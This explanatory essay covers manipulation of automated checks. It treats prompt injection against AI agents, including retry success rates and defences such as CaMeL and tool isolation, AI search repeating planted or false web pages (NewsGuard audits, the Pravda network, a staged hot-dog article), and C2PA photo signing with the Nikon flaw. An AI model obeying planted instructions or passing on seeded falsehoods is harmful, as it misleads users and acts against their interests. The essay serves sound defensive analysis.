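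Better models encourage growth in both. People have more reason to give an agent access to their email and bank accounts when it succeeds at nearly all its tasks than when it fails half of them. This greater reliance can increase exposure to attacks even while more capable models resist them better. Dziemian and colleagues cite a survey in which 62% of organisations were experimenting with agents. They note that low attack success rates still matter when an agent processes thousands of outside inputs a day.

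An employee who submits fake receipts needs a new one for each claim, but an attacker can write one web page that many agents read. If m agents read it, the attacker's expected income is m s G, while the cost of writing the page is incurred only once. A tenfold drop in s leaves that income unchanged if ten times as many agents read the page.

Attackers can also succeed more often by retrying. According to The Decoder, the success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be higher, at 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, and all 100 attempts failed against more than a third of them. Difficulty also varied in the competition, where participants found at least one way to break Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

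Nobody in this research has counted how many planted instructions agents meet on the live web. Security researchers have shown repeatedly that the attack works on commercial products. Zhan and colleagues cite cases involving ChatGPT plugins from 2023 that led to phishing links, leaked conversation histories and stolen code, and Dziemian and colleagues cite further cases in products up to 2025. These demonstrations show that a product is vulnerable, but not how often criminals exploit it. The hidden text in preprints is better evidence of use, because people who hoped to gain from it planted it in public, but that attack needed no access to anyone's accounts.

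### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

The easiest defence is to tell the model not to follow instructions in outside content. Nguyen and colleagues tested this and several alternatives on five models, using jobs and attacks on which agents were especially vulnerable. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the share of users' jobs completed for the models they singled out.

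| Defence | Attack success | Change in jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | – |
| Explicit warning | 14.3% | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite +42.4, GPT-4o-mini +8.6, Gemma-3-12B −16.9 |
| Labels around outside text | 25.7% | GPT-4o-mini −3.6, Gemma-3-12B −18.3 |
| Automatic rewording of outside text | 41.9% | not given |
| Separate safety classifiers | about 44% | not given |

Warnings worked much better here than against the sticky notes in Westerhoff's photographs. They also helped some models finish more jobs, presumably by keeping them on task. But the warned agents still followed about one attack in seven. All of these defences depend on a model, either the agent or a classifier, recognising text that the agent shouldn't obey.

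CaMeL, a design from 2025, instead limits what the text can do even if a model believes it. Suppose a user asks an agent to invite Dora to a chat group and says that her email address is on her website, as in one of the AgentDojo tasks. With CaMeL, the process is roughly as follows:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that will fetch the website, find an email address on it and send an invitation there.
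2. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts the address from the page.
3. Before each action, ordinary software checks where the data came from and whether the user's policy allows that use of it.

An instruction planted on the website to transfer money has no effect, because the program contains no payment step and the reading model can't add one. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with only restricting which services an agent may use, since an agent with permission to send email could still send private data to an attacker. CaMeL can block that message because it tracks where the data in it came from. According to the same paper, one weakness is that plans are written in a restricted form of Python, some features of which make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow.

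*The Framing Gap* (2026) supports the general approach. It tested defences against attacks that try to get an agent to leak a secret. Splitting the agent into a planner and a reader stopped the leak, as did limiting outgoing data to approved destinations. Passing trusted and untrusted text to the model through separate channels did not, because the model could still act on the untrusted text.

These designs work less well on tasks that an agent can't plan before it has read anything. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simpler method with the same drawback, in which GPT-4o chose the tools it would need before seeing any outside data and then had no access to the rest. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, whereas undefended GPT-4o had followed similar attacks in nearly half the cases. The method worked well because many user tasks only required reading, while the attacks required sending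 or changing something.

The method can't handle a request such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox", since the emails determine which tools the agent needs. In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attacker's. Under attack, the agent lost 15% to 20% of its performance on users' tasks with every defence in the AgentDojo test, including this one. An injection detector reduced performance even without attacks, because its false alarms stopped legitimate work.

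A list of approved destinations has a similar drawback. Dora's address is new, so it isn't on the list, and the agent would have to ask the user to approve it. Answering one such question is easy, but an agent that asks 50 times a day saves its user little time, and the user may start approving everything.

Dora's website could also show the wrong address. The planner would still send exactly one invitation, as the user asked, but it would go to a stranger. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a related limit in which a user asks for a hotel recommendation and one listing contains an instruction to recommend that hotel. The agent needs no extra tool to comply, and the user receives the kind of recommendation they expected. Isolation would not prevent this, nor would it protect against a listing that contains no instructions but gives false information about the hotel.

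## False web pages used as evidence by AI search

Suppose a traveller asks an AI search tool which hotels in a town have a heated pool. One hotel falsely advertises one on its website, and the tool repeats the claim with a link to the site. The page came from the hotel and contains no planted instructions, and the tool read it correctly.

### From a question to an answer with links

Google describes the process in a guide for website owners:

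1. The model turns the question into several related searches. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, one might be about herbicides and another about removing weeds without chemicals.
2. Google's ordinary ranking systems retrieve relevant, recent pages from its index.
3. The system reviews specific information in those pages.
4. The model writes an answer, with links to pages that support it.

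Source quality can affect the answer at three points. Spam filters can keep a page out, ranking determines which of the remaining pages the model sees, and the model may give some of those more weight than others. But none of these steps checks a claim directly against what it describes. The model can compare the claim only with other text, either on the retrieved pages or from its training.

AI search can give a false answer without drawing on a false page. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, by Strauss, Yang and colleagues, examined about 14,000 logged conversations with search-enabled models. Gemini answered without explicitly fetching any web content 34% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 24% of the time.

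A model that relies only on its training can't repeat an article published yesterday, so adding search raises r in the payoff formula from zero for such articles. But search also lets the model find corrections. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, recalls conspiracy theories for which the only rebuttal was in Turkish. A chatbot found and summarised it for him.

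### Fewer refusals and more false answers

NewsGuard, which rates news sites for reliability, audits chatbots in its *AI False Claims Monitor*. Its analysts test every chatbot on ten false claims from the news, presenting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. An answer that repeats the claim counts as false even if it includes a caveat.

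According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to live web search, which led chatbots to answer questions they had previously refused and to treat unreliable sites as credible.

Two other audits complicate that explanation. The table gives percentages, and the last column is calculated from the others.

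| Audit | False | No answer | Debunked | False, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch audit | 30 | 29 | 41 | 42 |
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 | 26 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 | 21 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 35 |

The launch figures come from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. The July 2025 figures, from an audit of 11 chatbots, come from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

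Between August 2024 and August 2025, chatbots gave more correct answers and more false ones. If they had answered every question in August 2025 but kept the previous August's error rate on answered questions, 26% of their responses would have been false. On that rough estimate, about half of the increase in false responses came from answering more questions. The other half could also be due to fewer refusals, if the questions that chatbots used to decline were harder.

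The July figures are harder to reconcile with the web explanation. Refusals had almost disappeared by then, yet chatbots repeated falsehoods only slightly more often than in August 2024. When they did answer, a smaller share of their answers was false than in the launch audit. The overall rate of repeated falsehoods then rose by 15 points in a month, but each audit uses only ten claims, so a few unusually persuasive ones could produce much of that jump.

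Results for individual chatbots also suggest that web access isn't the only factor. Perplexity has been search-based from the start, yet The Decoder reports that it debunked every false claim in August 2024 and repeated 46.67% of them a year later. The audit didn't explain the decline (Euronews, 2025). In August 2025, Claude repeated only 10% and Gemini about 17%.

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that over the year, developers gave chatbots web access and trained them to decline fewer prompts. Either change could increase false answers. A chatbot without search can still accept a false premise in a user's question, and one that writes propaganda on request hasn't necessarily been deceived by a web page. To separate the causes, NewsGuard could ask each chatbot the same questions with search turned on and off. Web access probably contributed to the increase,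 but the published audits can't show how much.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own stories. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be targeting chatbots rather than people, a strategy known as "LLM grooming". Falsehoods could enter chatbots through their training data or search results.

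NewsGuard then tested this strategy with false stories that the network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) concluded in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that it was working. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied with a smaller but more fully documented test in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*.

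| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025, from tests in April |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | 13 questions, five of them from NewsGuard |
| Repeated a falsehood | 33% | 5% (21 of 416 responses) |
| Cited a Pravda site | not given here | 8% (34 of 416) |
| Cited Pravda in support of a falsehood | not given here | 1% (4 of 416) |

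The Decoder adds that the chatbots in NewsGuard's test debunked the stories 48.2% of the time and gave inconclusive answers 18.2% of the time.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations mainly to data voids, topics that credible sources have barely covered. No chatbot cited Pravda when they asked three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. All 34 citations came in answers to NewsGuard's questions or to narrow ones based on Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring scheme, for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation.

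In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends its leading and malicious prompts by arguing that some real users want to confirm a belief or produce propaganda. That is a fair reason to include them, but the resulting 33% figure doesn't measure the risk to someone who asks a neutral question.

The 5% estimate is also uncertain. The researchers asked the same 13 questions 32 times each, across four chatbots, two cities and four repetitions, so the 416 responses provide much less information than responses to 416 different questions would. They ran the test about six weeks after NewsGuard published its findings. By then, developers could have corrected some answers, and coverage of the findings could have filled some of the data voids.

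In the same study, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited Pravda, while Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited it. So most of the false answers had no visible link to the network. They could have come from other websites, training data or the model's own guesses. Counting citations can't rule out grooming through training data, because a model doesn't cite what it learned in training.

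Later checks had mixed results. An informal test described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found no Pravda citations, and chatbots correctly rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested. However, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found the network's material in chatbot answers that didn't disclose its links to Russia.

The two explanations are compatible, because seeded pages are most likely to work on topics with little credible coverage. Lawfare describes false stories that spread across fringe sites until AI systems pick them up. Alyukov and his co-authors accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that the Pravda network does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk regardless of what other outlets have covered. If the only available page on a topic is false, an answer based on it misinforms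 the user whether or not anyone planted the page for a chatbot to find.

### One invented article

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain created his own data void by publishing an article on his personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* reports that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim as fact within 24 hours. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Germain's article took 20 minutes to write, and Claude did not repeat the claim as fact.

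Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that almost nobody had ever searched for the topic, so the page had little competition. The demonstration doesn't show that one article could change an answer about a well-covered subject. But *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the BBC found similar tactics in use for medical supplements and retirement finance. G is large in these areas, and a new supplement may have little independent coverage.

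Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider made a rival attempt with an article that put her first, but the AI tool still named Germain. He told Scientific American that this was probably because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim. The BBC article said the claim was false, so if he is right, the tool used a debunking as evidence for the claim.

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. When his interviewer searched for traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, whom Germain had also made up, Google's AI summary still presented them as real.

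In May, Google updated its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search results. Google says offending sites may rank lower or disappear from results. It describes the change as a clarification in its *Latest documentation updates*, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the update added no new rules. The policy gives Google grounds to remove a page once it detects manipulation, but doesn't help the model recognise a false claim on a page that the spam filters missed.

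### Do better models resist false pages?

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. All six had web access, and on average they debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. That is similar to NewsGuard's July 2025 result, but the new test included no malicious prompts, so the two results don't show a trend.

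NPR also compared AI tools with ordinary search links. Chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the links did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's did not. AI answers and search links pointed to state-controlled or state-aligned sites at largely similar rates, which suggests that the chatbots did better because of how they used the pages, not because they found better ones. The comparison is approximate because a page of links failed only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood, while a chatbot was judged on its answer.

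Citing better sources doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims about topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, although it had repeated nearly half of the false claims in NewsGuard's August audit. The two tests used different claims, and a product can choose good sources for most questions but still fail when no good sources exist. GPT-4o, the older of the two OpenAI models in the study, stood out for citing non-credible sources. This is only weak evidence that newer models do better, because the search system may also have changed.

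These comparisons all test complete products on the live web, where each system retrieves different pages. A controlled test would give every model the same pages and vary how many are credible. NPR describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich that suggests the mix of pages matters a great deal, because AI tools were wrong more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers, but those fact-checks can't cover a story invented after training ended.

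### Known publishers, copies and independent sources

Proof of who published a page would expose some falsehoods. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it; the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. But Germain's article about a fictional contest was on the author's own site, so proof of its origin would not have shown that the contest was made up.

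A publisher's identity is still useful evidence of its motives. NewsGuard asked chatbots how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek, relying on the Russian state outlet Sputnik, claimed that more than a third of the population had. When NPR asked about such a petition, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, with no public audit to support them.

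Probability theory shows what corroboration adds. Let L be the chance that a source reports a claim if it is true, divided by the chance that it does so if the claim is false. Each independent report multiplies the odds by L, so after n reports

odds that the claim is true = starting odds × Lⁿ

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4, and a site is six times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false (L = 6). One report raises the chance to 60%, and three independent reports raise it to 98%. If the second and third sites copy the first, the chance stays at 60%, because they would have published the claim whether or not it was true. When a company ranks its own product first, L is close to 1, because the company would probably do so however good the product was.

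NewsGuard counted 3.6 million Pravda articles in 2024 that spread 207 false claims, or roughly 17,000 articles per claim. A system that counts pages would mistake this repetition for widespread agreement. To avoid this, it has to trace the articles to their origins, which is difficult when sites translate or reword a story without naming their source.

A lack of coverage can also be evidence against a claim. Suppose a national newspaper would report a claim 90% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. If the claim initially has a 60% chance of being true, that chance falls to about 14% when the newspaper hasn't reported it. But if the subject is so obscure that the newspaper would cover it only 2% of the time even if the claim were true, the lack of a report is almost no evidence either way. In a data void, a system therefore lacks reports that contradict a false claim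 and can infer little from the lack of reports that support it.

Meta AI couldn't find official confirmation that more than 20,000 Ukrainians had stayed in France illegally. That was a reason to doubt the claim, since French officials would surely have addressed such a story. But the answer mentioned the lack of confirmation only in its sixth paragraph, after presenting the claim as reported fact.

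Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn users about data voids and pass those warnings to chatbots. A system could go further and refuse to answer until two independent sources agree. Microsoft has done something similar for the failed queries NPR sent it, which no longer produce an AI summary. A general two-source rule would have kept Germain's hot dog title out of AI answers. But it would also prevent a system from giving a small museum's opening hours if only the museum's website lists them.

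## Digitally signed images and what a signature proves

An insurer that receives a photograph of a dented car often has nothing else to check it against, whereas an AI search tool can compare a doubtful web page with a second source. If the camera signed the file, the insurer can check what kind of device produced it and whether anyone has changed it since. The signature doesn't show whether the dent was there before the policy began. Passport chips carry signatures of this kind, and medical scanners can add them.

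### How a digital signature works

Signing and checking a photograph takes four steps:

1. The camera computes a fingerprint of the file, or cryptographic hash. This long number is always the same for the same file, and changing a single pixel produces a different one.
2. The camera combines the fingerprint with its private key, a secret number, to make the signature.
3. The recipient computes the fingerprint of the file that arrived and uses the matching public key, which isn't secret, to check that the signature fits it.
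4. The recipient checks the certificate, a statement of whose public key it is. An organisation called a certificate authority issues the certificate and signs it with its own key.

RSA, a widely used signature method, does the second and third steps with remainders. If h is the fingerprint, s the signature and d the private key, and the numbers n and e make up the public key, then

s = hᵈ mod n

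h = sᵉ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Take n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and a photograph whose fingerprint is 4. The camera calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the signature is 16. The recipient calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4, and this matches the photograph. If someone has edited the picture so that its fingerprint is now 5, the signature still gives 4 and the check fails.

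With numbers this small, anyone can work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long to make such factoring impractical.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the file, and a forger can make a key too. The certificate connects the key to, say, a Canon camera. heise online's *Photo news* compares this to the padlock in a web browser, which also depends on a certificate that the website has to renew and the issuer can revoke. An issuer revokes a certificate when a key leaks or a device signs things it shouldn't. Revocation protects the recipient only if the recipient's software checks for it.

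### What a C2PA record contains

Most camera makers that sign photographs follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the standard grew out of two earlier projects, one from Adobe and one from the BBC and Microsoft. The public name for its records is Content Credentials.

According to C2PA (2025), each record has three parts: statements about the file, a claim that links those statements to the signer, and the signature. The specification lists 20 standard kinds of statement and requires two. One describes what the signer did, such as creating or editing the file, and the other contains the fingerprint that ties the record to the file. According to *New Setup Menu Item*, Nikon's cameras can also record the camera used, the date and time, and the photographer.

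When someone edits the photograph in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new record with its own signature and lists the original as an "ingredient". The file keeps the original's record but usually not the original picture, so a later viewer can't recompute the original's fingerprint. As C2PA acknowledges, the viewer has to rely on the editing program, which checked the original when adding it as an ingredient and recorded the result.

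A program that doesn't support C2PA leaves a gap in the image's recorded history. If someone crops a photograph in such a program and then opens it in one that does support C2PA, the signer of the new record implicitly vouches for the crop.

A viewer can check that the record is intact, that it belongs to this file, and that the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. An independent service can add a timestamp, which shows that the file and its record existed by a certain date.

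### One photograph from camera to insurer

Lena's car has a dented door, and she claims $2,400 for the repair. She takes a photograph with a camera that digitally signs its images, crops the photograph and uploads it to her insurer's website.

| Step | What happens | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The camera records its model and the time on its clock, then signs the file | A device with this key signed this file |
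| Timestamp | An independent service signs the date | The file and its record existed by that date |
| Cropping | The editing program adds a record and signs it | The program reported an intact original and a crop |
| Upload | The website keeps the file or makes a smaller copy | Nothing new, and the copy may have lost the record |
| Checking | The insurer's software checks the fingerprint, the certificate and whether anyone has revoked it | The file hasn't changed since the crop, and a recognised authority issued the signer's certificate |
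| Decision | A claims handler decides whether to pay | Nothing about whose car it is, or when and how it was dented |

The record would still make some frauds harder. If Lena used an image generator to add the dent, the camera's signature would no longer match the file. She could submit the picture without a record, or with a new record from the generator labeling it as AI-made, but an insurer that requires a camera record would reject both. In the payoff formula, the requirement raises d, the chance of being caught, for fakes that take seconds to make. It doesn't affect r, because the insurer's software reads the dent just as well either way.

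She could instead display the altered picture on a good screen and photograph the screen. The camera would then sign the new photo, which it really did capture. Holding a photograph up to a face recognition camera is the same trick, and both need the same kind of defence. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a 3D check for telling solid objects from pictures on a display. This check is a form of forgery detection, so it can make mistakes that a correct signature check can't.

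Like other forgery detectors, a depth check wouldn't catch a genuine photograph of a neighbour's car or of last year's dent. Every statement in the signed record could be accurate in both cases.

### The Nikon Z6III

The Nikon case shows how the signature itself can mislead. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released new software for its Z6III that made the camera the company's first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service, a C2PA system aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need people to trust their work. On 4 September, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered a flaw that let the camera sign image data it had not captured.

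Nikon, which had described the feature as a beta, confirmed the problem the same day. By 5 September it had suspended the service, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Nikon said in its notice that it was working on a fix.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack then got the camera to sign an entirely AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The suspension had stopped new users from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until it next connected to Nikon's cloud service. In mid-September, Nikon emailed registered users to say that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

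That was the right decision, but it also affected honest photographers. A certificate covers everything a camera signs, so revoking it removes the proof from a real news photograph as well as from the pug image. If Lena had used a Z6III that week, her insurer would have had to treat her genuine picture as unsigned.

Revocation also didn't stop many tools from accepting the fakes. PetaPixel reports that the available checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates by default, although Horshack's images failed when he turned that check on. Horshack said Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of one common tool to change its default.

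The problem remained the following spring. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reported that an image signed with a revoked Nikon certificate still passed as valid in Adobe's checking tool. Another tool marked it invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The paper dates the revocation to November 2025, about two months after Nikon's email. On 25 August 2026, almost a year after the suspension, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported that the service was still disabled.

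C2PA recommends storing a certificate's status in the record when the camera signs, or soon afterwards. That wouldn't have exposed the Nikon fakes, because the certificates were still valid when the camera signed them. Only a check made after the revocation could have caught the fakes. Golaszewski and colleagues say that C2PA made such checks optional to protect privacy, and that it allows them only by asking an online service about the certificate. They recommend mandatory checks against a downloadable list of revoked certificates, which would reveal less about which pictures people are checking.

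### Errors in the recorded history

Nikon's flaw was in one company's camera. Golaszewski and colleagues, whose team includes researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the US National Security Agency, also found weaknesses in the standard. They concluded in April 2026 that people shouldn't yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Three of their findings would matter to Lena's insurer:

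- **Dates.** The signed data don't refer to the timestamp, so someone can replace it without the checking tools noticing. If the insurer relied on the displayed date, an old photograph could appear to come from after the policy began.
- **Places.** The standard lets a camera leave parts of a file outside the signature's protection, so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone put the location there. The researchers changed it, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning.
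- **Expiry.** An image from a pilot project by Arizona's secretary of state passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. A disputed insurance claim can easily last that long.

C2PA says a trusted timestamp keeps a record valid for longer if it is added before the certificate expires, but someone has to remember to add it. C2PA also says its conformance programme holds products to the standard, while Golaszewski and colleagues say certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves. They also say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification incorporate some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns.

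Defenders of the C2PA standard answer many criticisms by saying that it documents a file's history and was never meant to certify truth. C2PA's explainer says that provenance alone can't show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) agrees that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer, and Poynter compares the records to a nutrition label. By this reasoning, a signed photograph of a screen is not a failure, because the record correctly shows that the camera took the picture.

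This seems a fair reply to the staged dent, but not to the altered date or the revoked certificate. Those are errors in the history itself, which the standard is meant to protect.

The reply also depends on people understanding the narrow claim. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that C2PA wasn't designed to establish whether a picture shows events truthfully, but say that promotional material has sometimes overstated what it can do. The explainer adds to the confusion by saying a badge can show that a file and its provenance are "authentic and intact". It defines authenticity as facts that cryptography can show nobody has tampered with, but a claims handler who sees "authentic" next to a photograph of a car will probably assume the damage is real. If the badge leads insurers to inspect fewer cars, it could increase the reward for a staged photograph, just as accurate reading software can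 when it leads people to stop checking.

Signatures can help honest people answer accusations that their images are fake, which is a better argument for them than their use against forgers. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS recalls that the group began building tools for trustworthy capture about 15 years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake. A signature could also help Lena if her insurer wrongly suspected that she had used AI to make the dent.

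### Signing inside the image sensor

On 9 September 2026, Apple (2026) announced Reference Image, a signing system of its own for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, describes how it works:

1. Each camera sensor generates its own private key in the factory and never releases it.
2. When the user turns on Reference mode, the sensor signs the raw picture before it leaves the hardware, together with the earliest time at which it could have been taken. The phone then adds a signature for details such as zoom, and soon afterwards a latest possible time.
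3. If the user wants a viewable version, Apple's servers check these signatures, do the minimum processing needed and sign the result.
4. The user keeps an ordinary photograph to edit and an unalterable reference image to compare it with.

If this works as described, it should prevent the kind of failure Nikon had, because a picture from elsewhere would lack the sensor's signature. Lena's insurer could also use the two time limits to establish the period in which she took the photograph, but not when the dent occurred.

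Apple puts the same signature on every reference image, so the signature doesn't identify the photographer. But InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that some developers objected that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, and also raised the problem of photographing a screen. Apple analyses the raw data for signs that they didn't come from a genuine sensor, and can revoke all of a sensor's images if they look wrong. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether this analysis looks for photographed screens.

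### Who signs photographs in 2026

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* names Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, as the first consumer camera with C2PA. Signing has since reached more photographers, but often with restrictions. In May 2026, Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that covers two camera models and starts in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. According to *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers* (Pageau, 2026), Sony opened its service in December to individual photographers, who can share the result of a check as a web report. The service covers still images but not video.

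Phones matter more for insurance claims because few people photograph a dented door with a professional camera. Google's phone cameras began adding C2PA records in 2025, according to Women's Agenda's *Phones could soon prove photos are real*. Apple's system is optional. At launch it wasn't available in China, and people in the EU could view reference images but not capture them.

Gregory lists Google, OpenAI and TikTok among the companies that use the C2PA standards. Adobe builds them into its editing software, and some image generators attach C2PA records to their output. But a company can support the standard in one product and lose the record in another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip the record. It doesn't give a measured rate, so an insurer would have to send signed test photographs through its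 own website, email and messaging channels to learn how many records survive.

When a file loses its signed record, C2PA lets software find the record in online storage by using an invisible watermark added to the picture or a searchable fingerprint of its content. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a watermark holds less information than the record but may survive when the record doesn't. If the watermark and the signed record conflict, a reviewer has a specific reason to investigate.

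### What a missing record means

When asked whether people should distrust pictures without records, C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" and says that it doesn't want such pictures to be universally less trusted. A calculation shows when the absence would matter. Let f be the share of submitted photographs that are fake, and a the share of genuine ones that arrive with a valid record. If no fake has a valid record, the share of unsigned photographs that are fake is

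f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

The table uses an invented f of 1%.

| Genuine photographs that arrive with a record | Unsigned photographs that are fake |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 16.8% |
| 99% | 50.3% |

At 2%, the insurer learns almost nothing from a missing record, like a hospital that receives an unsigned scan. Even at 95%, about five in six unsigned photographs are genuine, so an insurer that rejected them all would mostly be rejecting honest customers.

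The value of a is the share of customers whose devices sign their photographs, multiplied by the share of signature records that reach the insurer intact. If 40% of customers have phones with signing turned on and 30% of their records arrive intact, a is only 12%. An insurer can preserve more records by keeping uploaded files unchanged, or by having customers take the photograph in its own app, a form of trusted capture. It has little control over how many customers' phones sign, and it needs another way to check claims from people with older phones.

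### Laws on image records

Legislation so far has concentrated on marking AI-generated images. China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require providers to put a label in the file's metadata and, on some content, a visible label too. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required providers to mark AI-generated images in a machine-detectable form from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to comply.

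California passed a similar law for large AI providers, the AI Transparency Act, and an October 2025 amendment, AB 853, set its start date to 2 August 2026. The amendment also added two later requirements that affect genuine photographs. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must tell users when a file has standard provenance data and must not knowingly remove that data. Camera and phone makers must give users the option of recording the device and the time in the file on devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028.

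Rules for AI providers do little against a determined forger, who can remove the mark or use a generator that doesn't comply. California's rules for platforms and cameras could help Lena more, because they should increase the share of genuine photographs that arrive with a record. But most phones in use in 2028 will be older models that the camera rule doesn't cover, and her insurer's claims website may not count as a large online platform.

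## Economic models and rules for tests that can be falsified

An insurer that can't reject every unsigned photograph has to decide how much weight to give one. Economists have studied a general version of this problem, in which someone designs a test knowing that the people who take it can alter its inputs. The main papers predate cheap image generators, and some of their advice no longer applies.

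### Approving some unqualified applicants on purpose

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) uses emissions testing as its main example because carmakers have fitted software that lowers a vehicle's emissions only during tests. In the model, each applicant has a true quality, and an examiner wants to approve everyone at or above a baseline. The designer commits to the test in advance. Applicants know how the test works and always want approval. They can secretly present a higher quality than they have, at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. One big lie never costs more than two smaller ones that add up to it.

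The best test sets a standard at or above the baseline and approves those who meet it with some probability p, which is often 1. Anyone who shows less gets approval with probability

max{ p − C, 0 }

where C is what that applicant would have to spend to fake the standard, as a share of what approval is worth. This is just enough to make honesty pay as well as faking.

Suppose that approval is worth $100, the test approves everyone who meets the standard, and an unqualified applicant would have to spend $40 to fake it. Faking would leave him with $60, so he stays honest only if unqualified applicants who don't fake are approved at least 60% of the time (1 − 0.4 in the formula). If the examiner adopts a stricter standard that costs $80 to fake, that rate can fall to 20% (1 − 0.8). Once faking costs $100 or more, the examiner can reject every unqualified applicant without making it worthwhile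 to fake.

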